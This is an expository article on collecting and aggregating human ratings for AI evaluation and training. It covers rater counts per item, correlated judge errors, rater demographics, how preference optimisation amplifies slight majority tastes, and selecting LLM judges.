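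A student who would refuse expects 30% to say yes. If they know what the two groups predict, they should expect the geometric mean of the predictions to be about 0.371 for yes and 0.587 for no. Answering no would then score $\ln(0.70/0.587)=0.18$, while a false yes would score $\ln(0.30/0.371)=-0.21$. For a willing student, an honest yes would score 0.28 and a false no −0.23. Honest answers score higher because each student expects others to underestimate how common their own answer is.

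The method can therefore reward sincere reports of private taste, which makes it unusually well suited to questions with no right answer. But it assumes that there are many raters, that they start from the same beliefs about the population, and that people who give the same answer draw the same conclusion from it about the population. A rater who knows that their taste is odd breaks the last assumption, because liking something doesn't lead them to expect that others will. Honesty is also the best strategy only if the other raters are honest. A sincere answer can still reflect a passing mood, so the score doesn't replace a second round of ratings.

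### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues later used the same two questions to look for the right answer when the majority is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they choose the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

McCoy and Prelec describe a case in which the majority answer doesn't show which answer is true. Suppose that 80% of people will see evidence for yes if yes is true, and that 70% will see evidence for yes even if no is true. Most people then answer yes in either case. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, people who see evidence for yes will predict that 75.3% of the group will say yes, and the others will predict 74%. The average prediction is about 75% whichever answer is true. The share who actually say yes is 80% when yes is true and 70% when no is true, so in both cases the correct answer is surprisingly popular, meaning that more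 people choose it than the group predicted.

The rule works here because the predictions contain information about what people would have said if the facts had been different. Prelec and colleagues proved that it finds the correct answer given enough evidence and an unlimited number of people who reason perfectly and know how likely each kind of evidence is under each answer. They also assumed that evidence for an answer is more common when that answer is true. McCoy and Prelec turned the rule into a statistical model that allows for errors in reasoning, and reported that it performed well on data from seven studies, on questions ranging from artwork prices to skin lesion diagnoses.

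All of this requires the question to have a true answer. The students' predictions about the "Repent" sign average about 45%, and about 50% said they would wear it, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. But there is no fact about whether "one" would wear the sign beyond whether each student would. The rule would also give an answer on whether a joke is offensive. If 60% of people found it offensive and the group had predicted 70%, the rule would choose "not offensive", although the numbers would show only that people overestimated how many others would find it offensive.

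## How many raters, and drawn from whom

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 items, or 50 people about each of 20. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. The budget is N × K ratings, where N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item, so with a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items.

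### One more rater or one more item

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better people find one chatbot than another, averaged over the prompts that users send. Let $u$ be the variance of the true gap from prompt to prompt, and $e$ the variance that one rater's private taste and occasion noise add. If every rating comes from a different person, the variance of the estimated average gap is

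$$\frac{u}{N}+\frac{e}{NK}=\frac{Ku+e}{NK}.$$

With the total number of ratings NK fixed, the variance grows with K, the number of raters per item, so one rater per item is best however noisy the raters are. If the variance between items is $u=1$ and the variance from rater noise is $e=4$, using ten raters per item instead of one makes the variance 2.8 times as large. This is because adding a rater to an existing item averages out only rater noise, while adding a new item with its own rater also averages out differences between items.

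The result assumes that new items are free. If writing an item costs nine times as much as rating it once, the best K is $\sqrt{9e/u}$, or six raters in this example.

It also assumes that the developer wants an average. Someone who wants to know how well a model matches the rating distribution can get the wrong answer with too few raters. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive. One model calls it offensive 60% of the time, exactly as people do, and an overconfident model does so 80% of the time. The developer collects K answers from each model and K from people, then measures the total variation between each model's shares and the people's. On average, the results are:

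| Answers from each source (K) | Distance for the matching model | Distance for the overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.363 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

With one rater, the distance is the chance that the model and the rater disagree, and a model can reduce that by favouring the majority's answer. Testing a thousand such jokes with one rater each would make the developer more confident that the worse model is better. Cross-entropy avoids this problem if the models report probabilities, because its average over many single ratings approaches the value that the true shares would give. The need for many raters therefore depends partly on the metric.

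### The simulations in Forest vs Tree

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find the budget and the K that reliably show one model to be better than another. Their simulator works like this:

1. For each item, it draws the true share of people who would give each answer, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
2. It uses those shares to draw K human answers and K answers from model A, which is therefore as good as a model can be.
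3. It draws K answers from model B after replacing a fraction ε of the shares with random noise.
4. It scores both models against the human answers and records A's lead, then repeats all this 1,000 times.
5. It does the same with A's and B's answers randomly mixed, so that neither model is better. The p-value is how often the mixed models produce a lead as large as A's, and Pandita and colleagues count a result as reliable if it is at most 0.05.

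They fitted the simulator to the toxic comments used in jury learning and to DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety. They also used two questions about job-related tweets, as well as D3code, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the people's most common answer. "Wins" counts the items on which A is closer than B to the share of people who gave each answer.

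The table gives the smallest budget that was enough when ε was 0.3, with the K that produced the lowest p-value in brackets.

| What people judged | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code items | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
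| Job tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Job tweets, change of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

When the metric was total variation, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset, and the best number of raters per item (K) was always far above 10. When the metric was accuracy, one or two raters per item usually worked best. The exception was a question with 12 possible answers, probably because one or two ratings rarely show which answer is the most common. Korn and Welty recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote, and more raters, often over ten per item, for capturing the range of opinion.

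The largest values of K are somewhat suspect. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment covers only eight comments, and a budget of 500 with 500 raters per tweet covers only one tweet. This can work in the simulator because model B has the same amount of noise on every item, so a few items are enough to detect it. A real model might fail only on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include none.

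The table also shows the K with the lowest p-value, so a smaller K might have been enough. When Pandita and colleagues looked at confidence intervals instead, those for total variation were narrowest with one to ten raters. They haven't checked their results on new ratings because collecting them would have exceeded their lab's budget. The finding that distribution-sensitive metrics need more raters is easier to trust than any particular K.

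### Why single ratings won in machine translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of machine translation, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Professional translators marked the errors that 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems made in translating 181 documents. The researchers used a formula to turn the errors into scores and ranked the systems by average score. Three translators rated each translation, so the researchers could simulate smaller studies by sampling from the ratings.

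They measured how often repeating a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly the first time. For the same number of ratings, the order was consistently more stable with one rating on each of $n$ documents than with two ratings on each of $n/2$.

Both studies can be right. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, and the variance formula favours one rater per item for that purpose. Pandita and colleagues also mostly found one or two raters best for accuracy. They found an advantage for large panels when they compared whole distributions, which Riley and colleagues didn't do. Riley and colleagues tested only one rating against two, using trained raters who followed precise guidelines, and they warn that their advice may not suit untrained raters.

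With so few ratings per document, it matters who rates what. For English–German, stability roughly doubled when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. A harsh translator then lowers all the systems' scores, which leaves their order mostly unchanged.

Rating more items can also be better than collecting more votes per item when the goal is to predict a panel's votes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each extra vote on an item improves such a forecast on three datasets, including IEMOCAP and M3ED. On IEMOCAP, the first extra vote reduced the forecast's error by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and the second by 0.221. Across the three datasets, the second extra vote helped 32% to 38% as much as the first. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items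 beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Spreading ratings out therefore suits a developer who wants a rough idea of opinion on every item, but one who needs the exact split on a particular item needs a large panel for that item.

### When 1,000 ratings are not enough

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations for ratings on a numerical scale. They found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, including mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human raters' mean rating. With 1,000 items, a significant result on that metric required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

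Here too, the best use of a budget depended on the metric. For a count of the items each model wins, it was better to add items. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12. If a different panel had put A's error at 0.11, A would still have won the item, so reducing rater noise often doesn't change the count. Mean absolute error changes with every such shift, and Homan and colleagues found that as many as 100 raters per item could be worthwhile for that metric.

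These simulations treat each item's raters as a new group, but in practice the same person usually rates many items. If the same $K$ people rate every item and their leniency has variance $L$, this adds $L/K$ to the variance of a model's average score, no matter how many items they rate. Comparing two models with the same raters cancels general leniency, but not a rater's preference for one model's style.

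Pandita, Welty and colleagues allowed for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real raters and keeping each person's ratings of different items together. On DICES, the best number of raters per conversation (K) for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the largest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher. The required budget stayed at 1,000 ratings, which now covered only ten conversations.

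On the toxic comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, the best number of raters per comment (K) rose from 9 to 20 and the budget doubled to 1,000. For accuracy, the budget rose from 500 to 2,500. Each comment had only five real raters, so a simulated panel of 20 counts each person about four times. The ideal number may therefore be quite different from 20, but the increase still suggests that ignoring who gave each rating makes evaluations look more reliable than they are.

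The number of ratings needed also depends heavily on how different the models are. The most encouraging figures come from simulations with ε at 0.3, meaning that noise replaces almost a third of model B's answer distribution or its responses. On DICES, with raters tracked, reducing ε to 0.2 raised the number needed for mean absolute error from 1,000 to 2,500. For accuracy, 5,000 ratings were enough at 0.3, but even 50,000, the most tested, were too few at 0.2. Two versions of the same chatbot may well differ by less than these simulated models do.

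Adding raters can even do harm if each one then contributes too little. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) ranks models from many judges' comparisons. Adding judges improved the ranking when there were plenty of comparisons, but could make it worse when there were few, because each judge made fewer comparisons and the estimates for individual judges became noisier.

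### Errors that raters share

Hiring more raters does little good if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors correlate at $c$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\right),$$

which approaches $c\sigma^2$ as K grows and never goes below it. Another way to put this is that K raters are worth

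$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}$$

independent ones. This comes from the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. If $c=0.1$, a hundred raters are worth about nine independent ones, and a million are worth ten.

The correlation can be much higher among AI models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 LLM judges answer three sets of language-inference questions that many people had also answered. Measured by their mistakes against the official answers, the 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. In Kish's formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 to 0.49.

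Li and colleagues also asked how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human rating distribution as accurately as the 32 judges did. They found that it would take 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people for the three sets. When they extrapolated to an unlimited number of similar judges, these figures rose only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Four people per item would therefore do at least as well as any number of these judges.

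Choosing models that judged differently helped more than adding similar ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two in each. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, but the new panels were more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Some of the strongest models had been redundant because their answers were so alike.

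### A large sample of the wrong people

Even when a question has no right answer, a pool of raters can give a wrong estimate of what the population thinks. Suppose half the population belongs to a group in which 70% find a joke offensive, and half to a group in which 30% do, so 50% of everyone is offended. If 80% of the raters come from the first group, the expected result is 62%. With ten raters, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, which gives the developer reason to doubt the result. With 1,000 raters, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 65%, so the developer can be very confident in an estimate that is about 12 points too high.

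Weighting can correct this if the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. Each rating from the first group should count 0.625 times and each from the second 2.5 times, which brings the estimate back to 50%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 ratings weighted this way are only about as informative as 640 from a balanced pool. It fails if a group has no raters at all, or if the people who sign up for rating work differ from others in their group. Homan and colleagues note that a significance test accounts only for chance variation in sampling and can't detect an unrepresentative sample.

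Whom to sample depends on what the ratings are for. Predicting what customers will like requires ratings from customers. When raters vote on what a chatbot may say about other people, those people have a claim to take part, even if they never use the chatbot.

### Conversations that split the raters

Researchers need datasets with large panels to find out what small panels miss. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. The 96 raters came from India and the United States and answered 24 questions about whether the chatbot's last reply was safe.

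For about a quarter of the conversations, the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes were both between 15 and 25. A panel of the usual three to five raters would often miss such a division. If a population is evenly split, five randomly chosen people will still show what looks like a clear majority, at least four to one, 37.5% of the time. Even if the population is split 25 to 15, most of a five-person panel will side with the minority 28% of the time.

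Some of this disagreement was noise. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise four months later, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes are few for someone who may have answered thousands of questions, but 3,199 would be about 13% of that person's answers even if they had rated every conversation twice.

Indian raters differed from one another about twice as much as American raters did. Women's ratings were similar to one another and differed significantly from men's. A developer who hired only American women would therefore see less disagreement than the whole group has, and might conclude that the questions were clearer than they are.

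This work led to the DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) dataset. Its best-known part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate every conversation on 16 safety questions, and aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters per conversation.

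A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of the questions, and a third of the verdicts were unsafe. A trust and safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and five other experts had checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. With 104 raters, sampling error can't explain such a lopsided difference, so hiring more of the same people would not remove it. The experts write the rating guidelines, so the two groups may have been applying different standards.

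Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement by a standard reliability statistic, while White raters had the highest share giving their group's most common answer. These comparisons also involve few people, which limits what DICES can show about a group, however many conversations each person rates. The 13 multiracial raters produced 4,550 verdicts, but a couple of unusual people among them could change the group's results on every conversation.

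### Who flags an image

DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) applies the same approach to AI-generated images with many more people. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, each defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each had judged about 50 of 1,000 images together with their prompts, and every image had ratings from at least 20 of the groups. Raters earned \$22.50, or about 45 cents per image, so 1,000 ratings would cost roughly \$450 before fees.

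Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images that an earlier set of trained raters had disagreed about. Agreement about ordinary images would probably be higher.

On average, the differences between groups were small. For a randomly chosen woman and man, the probability that the woman found an image more harmful to herself was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure for Black and White raters was 0.57. These figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people rated how harmful others would find the image. Women agreed with one another only 4% more than they agreed with men. The most cohesive group was Black raters aged 18 to 27, who agreed with one another about 40% more than with everyone else.

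Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Each panel flagged an image if its average rating exceeded a threshold. The researchers repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half the runs. Of the 450 images that might show bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the others passed. White panels passed 17 that the others flagged. So a developer who hired five raters from a single group would get a different verdict than the other raters would give on about one in twenty of these images, and couldn't tell from those five ratings alone.

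As in the jury learning experiment, most disagreement is between individuals, so these figures are a fairly weak argument for choosing raters by demographics alone. They give a better reason not to draw every rater from one group, since that adds a consistent error that hiring more raters from that group can't remove.

Even DIVE's careful design leaves some people out. Its raters lived in Britain or the United States, spoke fluent English, had at least some college education, and had volunteered for studies with harmful content. People who find harmful images most upsetting were probably less likely to volunteer. Rastogi and colleagues also flagged raters who chose "not harmful" unusually often. To avoid removing people who were just hard to offend, they read each flagged rater's answers and comments before deciding whether to remove them.

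### Whose preferences a chatbot learns

Datasets of preferences between chatbot replies have also begun to record more about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English speakers in many parts of the world, with an emphasis on controversial and value-laden topics. Each rating is linked to a profile of its rater, and the raters had no guidelines on what makes a reply good. PRISM includes British and American samples that match each country's census.

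DIVE's equal groups measure small groups more precisely than a census sample does. If a group makes up 6% of the population, a census sample of 100 has about six of its members, and an estimate of their opinion has a standard error of about 20 percentage points when they are evenly split. A sample of 100 with five equal groups has 20 members of that group, which reduces the standard error to about 11 points. But its unweighted overall average gives the group more than three times its share of the population. A developer can get both estimates by recruiting equal groups and weighting the results by population share, though the overall estimate will be less precise than one from a census sample of the same size.

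PRISM has many raters, but a median of only six conversations per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a later dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 26, which gives more evidence about each person's taste. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated replies to each of 2,582 prompts, and according to its developers it was the first preference dataset in which several people rated the same prompt. This overlap makes it possible to separate differences in taste from differences between prompts. If one person prefers a formal reply to a question about divorce and another prefers a casual reply to a question about football, their tastes may differ, or the questions may call for different replies.

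The project also found a problem that recruiting more raters would not solve. Language models tend to write similar replies to the same prompt, so people with very different values may be choosing between two versions of the same answer. If both replies to the question about divorce recommend seeing a counsellor, a rater who would rather hear about their legal rights cannot express that preference. The researchers therefore generated sets of replies that deliberately differed, which made it easier for models to learn people's varied preferences.

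## What happens when a model is trained or judged on pooled ratings

Developers train models on ratings, so ratings affect which replies people see later. A survey only measures opinion, but training makes replies with high pooled scores more common and others rarer. A slight preference among raters can then become a strong one in the model's output.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of replies

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Suppose the starting model gives reply $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the reward model scores that reply $r(y)$. By a standard result, which Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, build on, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

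$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

Here $t$ is the strength of the optimisation, and a weaker penalty means a larger $t$.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a short reply or a detailed one, and 60% of raters prefer the short one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the short reply higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, and the odds of a short reply after training are $1.5^t$ to 1.

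| Strength of optimisation ($t$) | Short replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.97% |

At $t = 1$, the model writes short replies exactly as often as raters prefer them. At $t = 10$, it almost never writes the detailed reply, although 40% of people prefer it. With a 52–48 split, the share of short replies grows more slowly but still reaches 98% at $t = 50$.

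If users have the same tastes as the raters, a model that writes each kind of reply as often as raters prefer it gives the average user their preferred reply 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). A model that always writes the short replies most raters prefer raises this to 60%, so optimisation helps on average. But the minority, who would have got their preferred reply 40% of the time, now never get it. For a matter of private taste, a personalised reward model could avoid this loss.

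Developers can also optimise without training, by generating several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. With eight replies, the user sees a detailed one only if all eight are detailed, which happens 0.4% of the time. The result is the same whether 52% or 99% of raters prefer the winning kind of reply.

Adding raters makes slight majority preferences easier to detect. A panel of 11 picks the majority's side of a 52–48 split about 55% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 does so about 90% of the time. A developer with the larger panel can therefore optimise reliably for a difference that hardly anyone would notice. When there are more than two kinds of reply, the one with the highest Borda count comes to dominate, and it may not be most people's favourite.

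### A shared liking for familiar text

One shared leaning may be towards text that sounds familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at comparisons between replies that were equally correct, and found that people tended to prefer the one a language model considered more probable. They describe this as a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$ on top of the reply's real quality $q(y)$. Putting that score into the formula for training gives

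$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha t}\; e^{t\,q(y)}.$$

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their starting probabilities to a power. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a glacier 20%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $t = 10$, the power is 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. At $t = 20$, the river's share is 92%. This can happen even if no rater thinks the river is a better metaphor than the glacier, as long as raters find it a little easier to read.

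A larger panel wouldn't remove this bonus, because the raters share a preference for familiar wording. The bonus may not always be a mistake, since familiar wording can make one of two equally correct replies easier to understand. The loss of variety is a separate problem that a rater can't see, because someone who reads one river metaphor doesn't know that the model has given the same one to thousands of other people.

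Time metaphors are also the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which reports that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, partly because replies to one prompt often count as similar even when they express different ideas. Even if the similarity is real, it could come from similar training text as well as from pooled ratings.

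### Why stronger optimisation gains less

Before optimising anything, a developer can use PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), a method from Choi and colleagues, to forecast how much people's ratings will improve. The method requires some items that several people have rated, and scores for the same items from whatever the developer plans to optimise, such as a reward model or an LLM judge.

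Let $J$ be an item's quality according to people's average rating, $r$ its score, and $d$ the KL divergence of the optimised distribution from the starting one. Moving from a 50–50 split between two kinds of reply to a 72–28 split, for example, gives a $d$ of 0.10. For small $d$,

$$\text{gain in quality} \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d.$$

The first term comes from three steps:

1. Weighting items by $e^{tr}$ with a small $t$ raises average quality by about $t$ times the covariance of $J$ and $r$.
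2. The same weighting moves the distribution by $d \approx \sigma_r^2t^2/2$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores, so $t \approx \sqrt{2d}/\sigma_r$.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives $A = \sqrt2\,\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)/\sigma_r$.

$A$ measures how well the score tracks quality. Because of the square root, the optimised model has to move four times as far to double the gain, even if $B$ is zero. $B$ measures how the gain bends as the optimisation concentrates on high-scoring items:

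$$B = \mathbb{E}[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3],$$

where $\bar J$ is quality minus its average and $Z$ is the score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $B$ is negative, the gain levels off sooner.

Choi and colleagues also work out what happens when the score is the average of $K$ raters whose errors are independent. $A$ then equals $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation of quality times the square root of the reliability of the mean, so it always rises with $K$. $B$ has no such guarantee. Suppose that two raters correlate at 0.40, rater errors are symmetric, and most replies are good but a few are bad, so that quality has a skewness of −1. With quality measured in standard deviations, the formulas give:

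| Raters per item | $A$ | $B$ | Gain at $d = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.32 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| no limit | 1.41 | −0.33 | 0.41 |

Ten raters are much better than one, but infinitely many are only a little better than ten, and $B$ is negative in every row. Optimisation first moves the model away from its few bad replies, which improves quality quickly. The remaining replies are all fairly good, so choosing among them improves quality less, however accurately people have rated them.

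Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on datasets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They used one rater's scores as the target to optimise and the other raters' average as the measure of quality. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and forecast the gain on the rest. For the summaries, the average gain at $d = 0.10$ was 0.215 points. Forecasts that used only $A$ missed by 0.031 on average, and adding $B$ cut the average error to 0.017.

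Reliability alone predicted the gain poorly. When GPT-4o's scores replaced a human rater's, the average gain was 0.068 points. A forecast based only on how much the scores and the human averages varied missed by 0.151, so predicting no gain would have been more accurate. The bend was also sometimes upward. For the coherence of summaries, $B$ was −0.07 with GPT-4o's scores but slightly positive with scores from a measure of word overlap.

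These tests cover only gentle optimisation, up to a $d$ of 0.10. Picking the better-scoring of two replies usually goes further, with a $d$ of 0.19 if no replies tie, and full training can go much further. Choi and colleagues also trained a small language model, and its gain was about half what the ideal weighting would have produced. A second reward model measured that gain, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed an improvement.

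The result about adding raters assumes that all disagreement is noise around one shared quality. If some of the disagreement is private taste, a single user gains less than the crowd's average suggests. Optimising for a perfect crowd average would then give a typical person only a fraction of the initial gain they would get from optimising for their own settled taste. With the beholder indices that Leder and colleagues found, the first term of the formula implies that this fraction is 80% for faces and 51% for abstract art.

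### Replies that people like about equally

A reward model has its hardest job when all the candidate replies are good. To study this, Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had really sent to a chatbot. For 50 of them, they collected two kinds of rating:

- 25 people rated each of 15 replies per request from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings.
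- 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of replies per request, giving 12,500 comparisons.

Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. For the language models, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The automatic scores correlated less with human ratings when the replies were close in quality or when raters disagreed. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation with the average ratings was 0.38 across all 750 replies but only 0.15 for the 120 replies that divided raters most.

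Much of this drop could be simple arithmetic. A correlation compares a model's errors with the differences it is trying to detect, so it falls when those differences shrink, even if the errors stay the same size. If $\rho$ is the correlation over all replies, and quality in a subset varies only $u$ times as much, the correlation in the subset is

$$\frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.38$, halving the spread of quality lowers the correlation to 0.20. If the average ratings of the 120 disputed replies have about 0.37 times the spread of those of all 750, the formula gives a correlation of 0.15, and the model is no worse at judging disputed replies than others.

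The average human ratings probably span a narrow range in both comparisons. Jiang and colleagues selected replies of similar quality partly by removing those with unusually high or low ratings, which directly narrows the range. Selecting disputed replies also narrows it, because people can't disagree much about a reply whose average is near the top of the scale. For a reply to average 4.5 out of 5, at least half the raters must give it a 5. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 always average 3. The human averages are also less precise for disputed replies. If ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the average of 25 of them has a standard error of 0.28 points, which is large when the averages differ little.

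The drop therefore doesn't show that disagreement makes reward models less accurate. A better test would compare the size of their errors, in rating points, on disputed and undisputed replies. The subsets are also small. The most disputed 4% is only 30 replies, so a correlation computed on them has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

The low correlations still matter for training, whatever causes them. Once a chatbot is good, most of its replies to a request are close in quality, so training depends on the comparisons that reward models make badly. Suppose people like two replies equally, but the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. At $t = 10$, a model that started by giving both equally often will give the higher-scoring reply about 148 ($e^5$) times as often as the other. Jiang and colleagues worry about this too, and would like reward models to give such replies similar scores.

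### Choosing an LLM judge when two answers are reasonable

Developers also use pooled ratings to choose an LLM judge. They usually have several people rate each item, take the majority label, and pick the judge that matches it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this can select the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating.

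Under forced choice, a rater must pick one answer, while a "response set" lets a rater select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people read a sarcastic comment. Twenty think it is clearly toxic, 40 think it clearly isn't, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If those last 40 all pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, the result is 80 to 20 against toxic. With response sets, 60 people accept "toxic". A platform that removes a comment if at least half of people find "toxic" a reasonable label should remove this one, even though the majority label is "not toxic".

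Another comment might split raters 80 to 20 because 80 people are certain it is harmless. The two comments get identical forced-choice ratings, so adding raters would not reveal the difference. An LLM judge that answers "toxic" when in doubt will seem wrong about the first comment, and one that answers "not toxic" will seem right, even though the first judge suits this platform better.

Guerdan and colleagues simulated how often such problems lead developers to choose a poor judge. Majority labels were unreliable when people and LLMs tended to settle uncertain cases in opposite directions. Careless rating usually mattered less because it affects the human ratings against which every judge is compared, so it changes the judges' ranking less.

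Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. With a single rating per item, the decision to keep or remove an item differed from the whole population's in 30% of cases. But when raters could choose "maybe" if they found both answers reasonable, one rating per item led to judges as good as those chosen with three ratings and no such option, at a third of the cost.

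They then tested five LLM judges on real comments that people had rated for toxicity. With the usual method, majority labels, they would have chosen Claude Sonnet 3.5. It made the same keep-or-remove decisions as people 55% of the time, 34% less often than Mistral Small, which did so 84% of the time.

That figure depends heavily on an assumption. The dataset had only forced-choice ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess how many people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. They got 34% by assuming that 30% would have. When they assumed 20% or less, choosing a judge by majority labels gave the best of the five. As the assumed share rose from 0% to 40%, Mistral Small's agreement with people rose from 6% to 100%. A judge that flagged nearly every comment would show the same pattern, because a higher share makes more comments count as toxic. Mistral Small may therefore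 have won because of the assumption, while having little ability to tell toxic comments from others.

The published version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is broader, covering 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. It finds that judges selected with forced-choice ratings perform up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The 31% figure is a worst case, so a typical developer would lose less, but the remedy only requires asking raters a different question.

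### What a panel of LLM judges agrees on

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that a single LLM judge can score the same text inconsistently across repeated runs, and that in the worst case its scores are almost arbitrary. Averaging several runs reduces this occasion noise but not the model's lasting biases, such as favoring longer replies or whichever reply comes first. A developer can remove some of these biases, for example by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

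Using several models can help more. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), a pooled panel of LLM judges picked the reply people preferred for about 69% of English prompts, compared with 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. The panel may not be far from the limit, which would be 70% if people split 70–30 on every pair.

But the 32 judges that Li and colleagues tested were worth only about two independent ones, because they often made the same mistakes. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, help explain what judges share and where they differ. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of replies, choosing which reply was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and empathy.

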